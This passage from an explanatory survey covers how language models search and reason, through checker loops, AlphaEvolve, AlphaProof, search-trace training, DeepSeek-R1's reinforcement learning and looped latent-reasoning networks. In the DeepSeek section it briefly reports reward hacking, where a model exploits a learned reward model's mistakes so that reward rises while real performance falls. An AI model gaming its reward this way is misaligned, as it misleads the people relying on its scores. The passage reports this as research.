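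In one proposed framework, the model writes a plan and a set of checkers tests it. If a checker finds a fault, the program sends the fault back to the model and asks for another plan. If the checkers are sound, any plan they accept is correct, but the model still has to come up with it. With a standard plan checker and up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of ordinary block puzzles and 70% of delivery puzzles. On block puzzles with misleading names, it solved only about 10%, because it hardly ever suggested a workable plan.

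In a related experiment that included the Game of 24, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found that GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers and much better when a sound checker evaluated them. Most of the benefit remained when the program discarded the checker's explanations and repeated the same question until an answer passed.

The claim that models cannot plan has held up worst of any part of the case. The argument from fixed effort per token doesn't apply to a model that writes more on harder problems. In late 2024, Kambhampati's own group found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary block puzzles and 52.8% of those with misleading names. The argument for a checker still holds, because the model failed on 2.2% of even the ordinary puzzles and its output doesn't show which plans are wrong.

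The harder objection is that few real problems come in a form a checker can read. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to extend exact checking to ordinary written reasoning. After each step, a language model translates the premises and the conclusion into formal logic. A logic solver then tests whether the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. If they could not, the step is valid. If a step scores too low, the model receives a description of the fault and rewrites the step before continuing.

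GPT-4o mini's average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. It rose from 54.3% to 79.9% on one set of deduction problems, but fell from 61.9% to 54.6% on LogiQA, a set of questions from civil-service exams. The solver is exact, but if the model mistranslates a sentence, the solver checks the wrong statement. A model also has to judge whether the unstated assumptions behind a step are acceptable. Exact checking therefore works best on problems that are already stated formally.

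### AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof

Two systems from Google DeepMind show how far a search can go with an evaluator that cannot be talked into accepting a wrong answer. AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in May 2025, searches for better programs. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that runs the program and returns a score. The system then repeats a loop:

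1. Pick a promising program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Ask a Gemini model to suggest changes to it.
3. Run the changed program and score it, starting with easy tests so that bad ideas fail cheaply.
4. Store the program and its score in the database.

This is an evolutionary search, and its candidates do not form a strict tree, because a new program can borrow from several earlier ones. The database keeps programs of different kinds as well as the best ones, which counteracts the model's tendency to repeat itself. The model can be wrong most of the time, since each bad program wastes only one test.

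AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, which applied Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, used 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. When the developers switched off the evolutionary loop and repeatedly asked the language model to change the original program, results on two test problems were worse, so the gains did not come from sampling and checking alone.

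AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every line. A position in its tree is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a short command that applies a proof technique. Lean either rejects the command or returns the exact new list, so simulation errors don't accumulate. A network suggests commands and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a tree search derived from AlphaGo's chooses which positions to explore. When a command splits a statement into several cases, the search has to prove all of them, so it concentrates on the hardest.

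AlphaProof succeeded with the training cycle that had failed for DeepSeek. Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Each proof that Lean accepted became training data, which improved both the suggestions and the estimates for the next round. For a very hard problem, the system also generated many variations and trained on those before returning to the original.

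At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini with extended reasoning scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, working within the contest's time limit and in ordinary language rather than Lean.

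## Training a model to search in its written reasoning

A search program needs rules set in advance for what counts as a step, when to score one and how to go back. A model that writes long reasoning could carry out the search in its own text. It can propose an option, follow it for a few lines, find that it fails and return to an earlier point, since attention gives it access to what it has already written. It could also adapt its search to the problem.

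Ordinary text gives a model little practice at searching, because books and articles mostly present finished solutions and leave out failed attempts. Some researchers have therefore trained models on written records of search. Developers of today's reasoning models mainly reward right answers and let the model work out how to reach them.

### Imitating a search algorithm

In *Beyond A** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained small transformers to write out the steps of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. A* keeps a list of places it could explore next. For each one, it adds the distance travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining, then explores the place with the lowest total. In a maze, the estimate is the number of squares across plus the number up or down to the goal, ignoring walls.

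The researchers logged a line of text whenever the algorithm listed a square or explored one. One example is a three-by-three maze with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0). The log first lists the start, with 0 steps taken and an estimated 3 to go. Exploring it adds the square at (0, 1), with 1 step taken and 2 to go. Exploring that square adds (0, 0) and (1, 1), both with 2 taken and 1 to go. The algorithm breaks the tie by exploring (0, 0), reaches the goal, and ends the log with the four squares of the route. The log also contains (1, 1), which the algorithm listed but never explored.

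Some models learned to write a log of the search and then the route, while others learned to write only the route. The logs made the text 10 to 100 times as long, but the models that wrote them needed far fewer training examples and did better on larger mazes. On more than 90% of test mazes, they wrote thousands of tokens without a mistake. If errors were independent, writing 2,000 tokens without a mistake 90% of the time would require an accuracy of about 99.995% per token.

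The researchers repeated the test with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table shows results on 200 new puzzles.

| Model | Parameters | Solved | Solved with a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Log, then plan | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
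| Plan only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

Searchformer is the log-writing model after three rounds of further training. In each round, the model wrote 32 logs for every training puzzle. The researchers kept the shortest log if it led to a shortest plan and was shorter than the original, then trained the model on the new collection. The 32 logs had to differ from one another, so the A* program that produced the first examples had broken ties at random. On puzzles that Searchformer solved with a shortest plan, its logs were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

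Searchformer writes out fewer search steps than A* takes, but it probably doesn't save computing time. An ordinary program performs a step of A* almost instantly, while Searchformer needs a forward pass for every token. A model 17 times its size solved about as many puzzles without writing any search, so on these puzzles, writing out the search mainly made up for having a smaller network.

### Learning from dead ends

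The A* logs always end in success. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on cruder searches, including failed ones. They used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies by puzzle. Twelve simple programs, built from breadth-first and depth-first search with two rules of thumb for scoring, produced 500,000 search records for puzzles with four numbers. About 57% of the searches reached the target.

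In one puzzle, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A direct solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. The search record instead lists five possible first steps, beginning with 74 − 44 = 30. The search then returns to that step and tries 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12. Subtracting 12 from 30 would give 18, but because the search is breadth-first, it explores the other branches before trying that.

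A 250-million-parameter model trained from scratch on such records solved 51.3% of new puzzles, compared with 25.7% for the same network trained on 500,000 correct solutions without search. The search model made about two arithmetic mistakes per record and did not closely follow any one of the twelve programs.

The comparison favours the search model because a puzzle counted as solved if the right path appeared anywhere in the text, and a long search record contains many attempts instead of the single one in a direct solution. The result shows that a model can learn to explore and backtrack in text, but not that this is the best use of so many tokens.

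The researchers then trained the model further on its own successful records, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A reinforcement learning method that also rewarded short records raised it by about 6 points. The improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 training puzzles left unsolved in the original records. They solved only about 4% of another 10,000 that none of the twelve programs could solve, which is a better test of whether the models had found new ways to search.

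A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), builds better records by combining failed searches with correct solutions. When a search fails to find the next correct step, the method inserts that step after the failed exploration and has the model continue from there. The resulting text shows a search recovering from a mistake, in words the model would be likely to write.

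Both approaches depend on a program that can already search the problem, and the records quickly become long. A Countdown record can reach 60,000 tokens with five numbers instead of four. An A* log may grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

### Difficulty with larger graphs

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues studied how this kind of learning changes as the problem grows. Given a map of points joined by one-way lines, a small transformer had to name the next point on a route from a start to a goal. The researchers generated new maps throughout training, so the model could not run out of examples.

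The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. In most randomly drawn maps, looking one or two steps ahead is enough to pick the right direction, and a model trained on them did poorly when it had to look further. The researchers then built a set of maps that had no useful shortcuts and were evenly divided by how many steps ahead the model had to look. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these was nearly perfect on maps of up to 41 points. But when the training maps required looking at most 12 steps ahead, the model could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more.

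The trained network searched from every point at once, in a single forward pass, with no written steps or backtracking. For each point, it stored a set of other points reachable from it, and each layer merged overlapping sets, so a set could double in size from one layer to the next. This fits the theoretical result that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the map's size.

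Learning became much harder as the maps grew. The researchers trained an eight-layer model from 14 random starting points for each map size, and on the larger maps almost none of the runs succeeded within 236 million examples. Making the network bigger did not reliably help. When the model could write out its steps, as in a depth-first search, three layers were enough at every map size tested, but the models still struggled to learn as the maps grew.

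Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training will not give future transformers a robust ability to search. Their evidence supports this for small networks trained from scratch on one task. They acknowledge that much larger models, training on gradually harder problems, or looped networks might do better. Reasoning models also start from a network already trained on much of the internet, and their developers train them differently.

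### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning can train a model without records of search. The model makes attempts, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer automatically, by comparing it with the known answer in mathematics or by running tests on code.

Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI first became confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models in mid-2023, through its work on a project named RLSlow. The company announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the country's mathematical olympiad. OpenAI attributed these results to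 large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish the method.

DeepSeek published a detailed recipe four months later. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a first model, R1-Zero, that the company trained from a base model without any examples of good reasoning. Each training step works like this:

1. Take 32 questions and have the model write 16 attempts at each, with the reasoning before the answer.
2. Give each attempt one reward if its final answer is correct and another if it keeps to the required format.
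3. Compare each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same question.
4. Adjust the network to make the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely, within limits on how far it can change.

The comparison in the third step uses the formula

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about solving the problem. The method therefore relies on problems that the model can solve some of the time.

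The reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, and the advantage applies to the whole attempt. Suppose a model starts badly, writes "this can't be right", tries another method and reaches the correct answer. Training makes all of this text more likely, including the bad start. If attempts with checking succeed more often than those without, checking becomes more common over thousands of training steps without anyone labelling it as useful. Pointless habits that happen to accompany correct answers can spread the same way.

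R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its score on the hardest level of another mathematics benchmark rose from about 55% to 90%. The run used about 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000, not counting the cost of the base model.

DeepSeek used rules instead of a trained verifier because models learn to exploit a verifier's mistakes during large-scale training. It ran into this problem later when it used a model of human preferences to reward helpful answers. The reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The company then restricted that reward to the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage.

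R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the released model, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers. It also rewarded the model for reasoning in one language, which slightly lowered performance on code in a test on a smaller model.

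### More checking and backtracking

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. DeepSeek counted uses of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

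These counts are weaker evidence of search than they look. Longer answers contain more of most words, so reflection may have grown less as a share of the text than in raw count. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, close to when "wait" became frequent. Answer length and accuracy both jumped when it did.

The paper's best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and squared both sides, as it had at the start. The published lines clearly show the model returning to an earlier step, but not trying a new idea.

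Models show some of this behaviour before the training. Kim (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted mistakes in the reasoning of several open models, including some not trained in long reasoning, and found that the models often corrected the mistakes. Kim suggests that training for reasoning amplifies habits that models already have. Like Phan and colleagues' test with planted errors, this test probably overstates the habit of self-correction.

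### Why some models improve and others stall

If reinforcement learning amplifies existing habits, a model that lacks them should gain little. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with similarly low scores on Countdown and received the same 250 steps of training. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

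The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' text. One of their puzzles asks for 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and it can illustrate each of them:

- Verification compares a result with the goal, for example by working out that (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 does equal 32.
- Backtracking abandons an approach that isn't working. A model might see that 30 × 4 = 120 is far too high and start again.
- Subgoal setting aims for an intermediate result, such as making 8 from three of the numbers.
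- Backward chaining starts from the target. Since 32 is 8 × 4 and a 4 is available, the remaining numbers have to make 8.

Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-70B still seldom backtracked, despite having more than 20 times the parameters, so size alone did not produce these behaviors.

To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, the researchers briefly trained Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display those behaviours. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when every example solution ended in a wrong answer, so the gain did not depend on correct examples. Extra length did not explain the gain either, because Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% accuracy when the examples contained no reasoning or meaningless filler of the same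 length.

The filler is a flawed control in that it removes all the useful arithmetic along with the four behaviours. Another experiment deals with this by comparing mathematical web pages that contained the behaviours with pages that mostly lacked them. The researchers had a model rewrite both sets in the same format, then trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other before reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen only after training on the pages that contained the behaviours.

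When the initial examples showed all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced the other two. Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked, so less written reflection doesn't always mean less search.

These experiments make a good case that early habits determine how much small models gain on Countdown. The game suits backtracking unusually well because it has many dead ends and every answer is easy to check. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other behaviours. Their work also doesn't establish whether the training lets a model find solutions that the base model never could, or only makes it more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already find.

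### What OpenAI disclosed and what outsiders inferred

OpenAI has said much less about o1 than DeepSeek has about R1. El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo (2024), who contributed to o1, said in a talk, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, that the model had developed its skills, including breaking problems into smaller steps and correcting errors, through reinforcement learning. Users could not see the full reasoning. *OpenAI o1*, a set of notes on the company's 2024 material, points out that OpenAI did not disclose the reward, the mixture of training data or how it sampled attempts.

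Outsiders guessed at how o1 was trained, often using AlphaGo as a model. A primer also titled *OpenAI o1* suggests that the model could generate search traces as it answers questions, and that the successful traces could become training data for later versions. This is plausible, but nothing OpenAI published about o1 confirms it.

DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 on the AIME without tree search, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2%. R1 writes a single continuous text with no search program around it. DeepSeek had tried tree search during development and dropped it. These results made it less likely that such performance required tree search, as many had guessed, though OpenAI may still have used a different method for o1.

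### Effort settings and parallel reasoning

By 2026, developers commonly let users choose how much a model reasons. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July, comes in three sizes with about five or six effort settings each (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). OpenAI had documented a simple form of this in 2025 for gpt-oss, its family of open models. The setting is a short line in the prompt, and OpenAI trained the models to write longer reasoning, on average, at higher settings.

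The checklist includes a stopping rule that depends on what the search has found. With an effort setting, the user decides roughly how persistent a reasoning model should be, but the model can still finish early on an easy problem and continue on a hard one. A higher setting lets the model reason for longer, though it can use the extra reasoning to check one answer several times instead of trying alternatives.

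Some products also run several lines of reasoning at once. GPT-5.6's "Ultra" setting splits a task among four copies of the model, called subagents. Raschka says its main benefit is speed and expected it to score about as well as the highest single-agent setting, but OpenAI had not published benchmark results for it at the time. Google DeepMind said the Gemini system that won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them before answering.

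When a model reasons in a single text, an early mistake stays in view and can influence everything after it. Parallel reasoning avoids this weakness. Whether it is deliberate search depends on when the lines of reasoning exchange information. If they run separately and the system merges them only at the end, this is close to drawing several answers and choosing among them. If one line's failure changes what the others try, the system meets the checklist's requirement that rejection should guide the search. The companies' public descriptions rarely give enough detail to tell which of these their systems do.

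### What these systems had achieved by late 2026

By late 2026, such models had helped solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) had announced three results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any method for solving SAT problems must be. These results show what the whole process can achieve, but not how much search contributed, because a proof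 leaves out the attempts that failed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Knowledge from training, human direction, long reasoning and feedback from a proof checker could each have been decisive, and nobody has published a comparison that removes them one at a time. The argument is also hard to study because of its length. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages.

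## Searching in hidden layers instead of in text

A model that searches in writing has to put every option, prediction and rejection into words. A network might search more efficiently in the vectors inside its layers, comparing alternatives before it writes anything. Researchers have looked for signs of such hidden search in ordinary networks. They have also built networks that run the same layers several times per token, which should allow more steps of hidden search.

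### Looking ahead in a single pass

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million chess games. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, had scored the legal moves in each position, producing about 15 billion scores for training. The trained model predicts a score for every legal move and plays the one with the highest, without working out any replies. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only about 2300 against other programs.

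Good play is therefore poor evidence that a system searches while it plays. Search did contribute earlier, because Stockfish looked ahead to produce its ratings, and the network learned from those ratings to make quick judgements. The experiment does not show whether the network also looks ahead within a single forward pass.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program, without its usual tree search. The network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on puzzles and on slightly altered versions of them, then copied the vector for a single square from one run into the other. The square where the player would move two turns later, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. The researchers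 also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations. In positions with a single best line, it predicted the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time.

Leela's network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one in one pass. Each test followed a single line of play, so the results don't show whether the network compares several lines or rejects any.

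*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports something similar in a language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its activations already contained "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

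The model represented two candidate words internally, selected one, and worked backwards from it to write the line. This is planning, but it involves little search, since nothing in the experiment suggests that the model drafted a line for each word and kept the better one. The result fits the limited depth of a single pass.

### Running the same layers again

Looped networks add steps by reusing their layers. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the Universal Transformer (2019), which repeated its layers and had a mechanism that determined when to stop. Few researchers pursued looping until 2025, when looped networks with billions of parameters began to do well.

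One of these was Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It produces each token like this:

1. Two ordinary layers turn the text so far into vectors.
2. The network fills a second set of vectors, the hidden state, with random numbers.
3. A block of four layers reads the hidden state together with the vectors from step 1 and computes a new hidden state.
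4. The same block, with the same weights, repeats step 3 a chosen number of times.
5. Two final layers turn the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

With 32 repetitions, the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers while storing only eight. Each loop receives the input again, so the question remains available however much the hidden state has changed. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, so Huginn can stop after almost any number and still produce a usable prediction. Users can therefore increase the model's computation without retraining it or having it generate more text.

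Another method, Coconut, reasons step by step without writing the steps in words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues fed the network's final vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. A looped network applies its layers repeatedly to a single token, while Coconut adds positions that later ones can attend to. Both methods feed results from upper layers back into lower ones, which attention alone cannot do.

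Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on a small model, GPT-2. It scored 97.0% on logic puzzles that required finding a chain of statements among many, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On school word problems, it scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9%. The puzzles contain many dead ends, and the researchers suggested that one vector can hold several possible next steps at once, much as breadth-first search does.

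So far, the evidence for that suggestion is weak. *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) cites a proof that such vectors can in theory represent many branches at once, but also two 2026 studies in which similar patterns appeared in networks without any recurrence and did not always affect the answer. If a network would give the same answer without a pattern that looks like search, the pattern is not enough to show that the network found its answer by searching.

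### Changes of mind between loops

Huginn is unusually easy to observe because its final layers can turn the hidden state into a prediction after every loop. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) recorded how the probability of each answer changed over 30 loops on 260 four-choice questions, repeating each question with the answers in 25 different orders.

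One question is what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. At first the four answers are about equally likely. Then "fish" becomes the most likely, but after more loops the network switches to "echinoderm", the correct answer.

Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking when one answer led for at least three loops in a row and a different one later led for at least three and remained the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases, and the network ended on the right answer in 52% of those.

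The paper also reports that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking than in cases without. If that is a relative difference, the network was right about 39% of the time when it didn't backtrack. (If the 34% is in percentage points, the figure would be 18%, worse than guessing.) The difference doesn't show that backtracking caused the higher accuracy, because the cases without backtracking include every one in which the network settled on a wrong answer early and stayed there.

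A better test would compare the leading answer before and after each reversal, to show how often the network gave up a right answer. The published breakdown lists only reversals away from wrong answers. The abandoned answer was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question in 72% of reversals, the second closest in 22% and the least close in 6%. Since these add up to 100%, either the network never gave up a right answer or the breakdown omits the cases where it did.

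The network also needed more loops for harder choices. Cui and Ye counted the loops before the probabilities nearly stopped changing, and found that plausible wrong answers required 54% more than answers unrelated to the question. Unrelated answers therefore shortened the exploration by about 35%, although the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 54%. When none of the four answers was right, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 loops.

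By the first section's checklist, this is partial evidence of search. The network drops one answer for another, and the time it takes depends on the problem. However, the question supplied the candidates and the researchers set the number of loops, so the network didn't generate options or decide when to stop. The probabilities also don't show whether it worked out any consequences. A first impression based on word association, followed by slower recall of the facts, would produce the same curve for the starfish question. Cui and Ye describe the process similarly, as fast retrieval with a slower correction.

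A 2025 study cited by Sesodia and colleagues decoded Huginn's hidden states in a similar way but found little evidence of a chain of intermediate results from loop to loop. They also cite work in which trained looped networks settled into a cycle and repeated the stages of an ordinary network on each loop. These findings make it harder to treat every loop as a step of reasoning, but they don't contradict the reversals, because a network can change its answer without building up a chain of results.

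### Transplanting a hidden state

A researcher can test whether a model uses a hidden state by replacing it and checking whether the answer changes. Cheng and Zhang did this in September 2026 with small four-layer Coconut-type networks. Each problem consisted of statements such as "A is B" and "B is C", which form a map of one-way connections. The network had to choose which of two names could be reached from a starting name. Training problems needed three to six steps, and the harder test problems needed seven to twelve.

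The researchers trained five versions of the same network and transplanted hidden states in three of them.

| Version | What it does before answering | Accuracy on longer problems | Effect of transplants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Low | Not tested |
| Written proof | Writes the shortest chain of statements | Lowest | Not tested |
| Pause | Reads six identical filler tokens | Low | No step-by-step pattern |
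| Full latent | Feeds back six vectors, can also reread the problem | High | Unclear pattern |
| Bottleneck | Feeds back six vectors and answers from those alone | Highest | Clear step-by-step pattern |

For the transplants, the researchers made pairs of problems with opposite right answers that differed only in where two connections led, at a chosen distance from the start. They ran the network on both problems, replaced the vector at one step of the first run with the vector from the same step of the second, and let the first run continue. If the network works outwards from the start, a difference close to the start should matter in the early vectors, and a distant one only in the later vectors.

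The bottleneck version behaved this way. In eight-step problems with a difference four steps from the start, a transplant at the most effective moment raised the share of reversed answers by 69.9 percentage points. The researchers then found that eight of the network's 20 components were enough to reproduce about 91% of its answers on the longer problems, compared with about 56% for eight chosen at random. Since only six vectors had to cover up to twelve steps, each must have advanced the search by more than one step on average.

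Changing the supposed intermediate result changed the answer in the predicted order, which is strong evidence of a search procedure in hidden vectors. The network keeps track of which names it can reach, extends that set, and finally checks which of the two answers is in it. This is narrower than human deliberation because the network never has to reject an unpromising branch or go back. Saparov's small transformers learned much the same method and carried it out in a single ordinary forward pass.

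The design may also have pushed the bottleneck version towards this solution. It could not reread the problem when answering, so the six vectors had to contain everything it needed. The full latent version could reread the problem and did nearly as well on long problems, though its pattern was much less distinct.

The poor result for written proofs is weak evidence about written search, because that version learned only from the shortest correct chains, which had no dead ends to recover from. It tended to choose its first step by counting the connections into and out of each name, a shortcut that worked on training problems. Models trained on records of failed attempts might have done better.

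### Repetition along a single path

Sesodia and colleagues gave looped networks a task that involves no choice between alternatives. The prompt lists the connections of a ring of 16 points in shuffled order, with each point leading to exactly one other. The network has to follow these connections for a given number of steps and name the point it reaches.

One experiment compared a block of four layers, looped eight times, with an ordinary network of 32 layers. Both run 32 layers per pass, but the looped network has only an eighth of the parameters. When both were trained at the same learning rate, the looped network learned the task in all five attempts and the ordinary one in none. The gap depended heavily on that rate. At a lower rate, the ordinary network succeeded in four of five attempts, and at a still lower one, each network succeeded in only one.

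The two networks solved the task differently. In the looped network, probes found the intermediate points one after another, a few layers apart. In the ordinary network, trained at the lower rate, they found none of these points in the first 25 layers, then all of them within a few layers near the end. When the researchers replaced the looped network's hidden state partway through with one from a prompt that started at a different point, its answers changed, so it was using the intermediate points.

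A looped network can therefore learn to repeat a useful operation, and probes can track it as it does. But the ring had only one path, so the network advanced step by step without evaluating alternatives. Repeated computation need not be search, so finding a sequence of intermediate results in another looped network would not show that it searches unless some of those results belonged to options it later rejected.

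### When more loops stop helping

Extra loops often make the answer worse, whereas in a search with a sound stopping rule they would at worst waste time. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Ouro, a family of looped models designed for four loops. After eight loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter version scored 20.47% below its peak on school word problems.

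They looked for the cause in small networks that learned to add four-digit numbers using four loops. In some designs, the values in the hidden state kept growing until the later layers could no longer use them. In others, the state stayed within bounds but settled at a fixed point that gave wrong answers. A fixed point is a state that the block returns unchanged, so further loops have no effect.

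Varying the number of loops during training helped. The full method also penalises the network if a small change in its hidden state grows from one loop to the next, which encourages it to settle. With this training, Ouro fell only 8.26% below its peak after eight loops, and the peak was 4.01% higher. However, a network can settle as firmly on a wrong answer as on a right one.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, studied that problem in the Tiny Recursive Model, a small looped network that solves puzzles and does not handle language. They tried running the model for far longer, and they also tried adding random noise to its hidden state to get several attempts. Then they put a search program around the model.

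The program picks a cell where the network's prediction is uncertain and fills in a different value, as if it were part of the original puzzle. The network then restarts from its initial hidden state. If its solution contradicts the inserted value or the original ones, the program ranks that guess lower. The program keeps the best guesses and adds more values to them, as in beam search. If that fails, it gives the network the same puzzle in an equivalent form.

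The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when no rule-based checker helped choose the answer. Nurikabe and Tapa are puzzles solved by shading cells in a grid.

| Method | Sudoku | Mazes | Nurikabe | Tapa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard number of loops | 86.0 | 91.6 | 83.8 | 72.8 |
| Many more loops | 98.1 | 85.1 | 80.9 | 67.7 |
| Several attempts with random noise | 98.3 | 91.8 | 84.9 | 74.9 |
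| Outside search program | 99.7 | 99.1 | 88.4 | 86.7 |

More loops helped a lot with Sudoku but lowered accuracy on the other three. Even with a checker to pick out any right answer found along the way, the maze score with extra loops was still 91.6%. So the extra loops found essentially no new maze solutions, and without the checker, the network sometimes gave a wrong answer a higher confidence score than a right one it had already found.

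The outside program did better than the other ways of scaling up and used far less computation. It added a way to try a different assumption and abandon it, which the loops lacked. The gain probably depends on puzzles having cells where a program can write a guess, and a question in ordinary language has no obvious equivalent.

### What a loop is worth

A looped network saves memory because it stores fewer layers, but running one layer twice takes about as much computation as running two different layers. Whether looping is worthwhile therefore depends on how a looped network compares with a larger ordinary network that uses the same computation.

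Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 networks with one, two, four or eight loops. All of them ran 20 layers per token, so the ones with more loops had fewer different layers. The researchers then fitted a formula for the size of the ordinary network that would predict text equally well:

equivalent size = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the loop,

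where r is the number of loops. An exponent of 1 would make every repetition as good as a new block of layers, and an exponent of 0 would make repetition useless. At 0.46, four loops are worth about 1.9 blocks and eight loops about 2.6. A network with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

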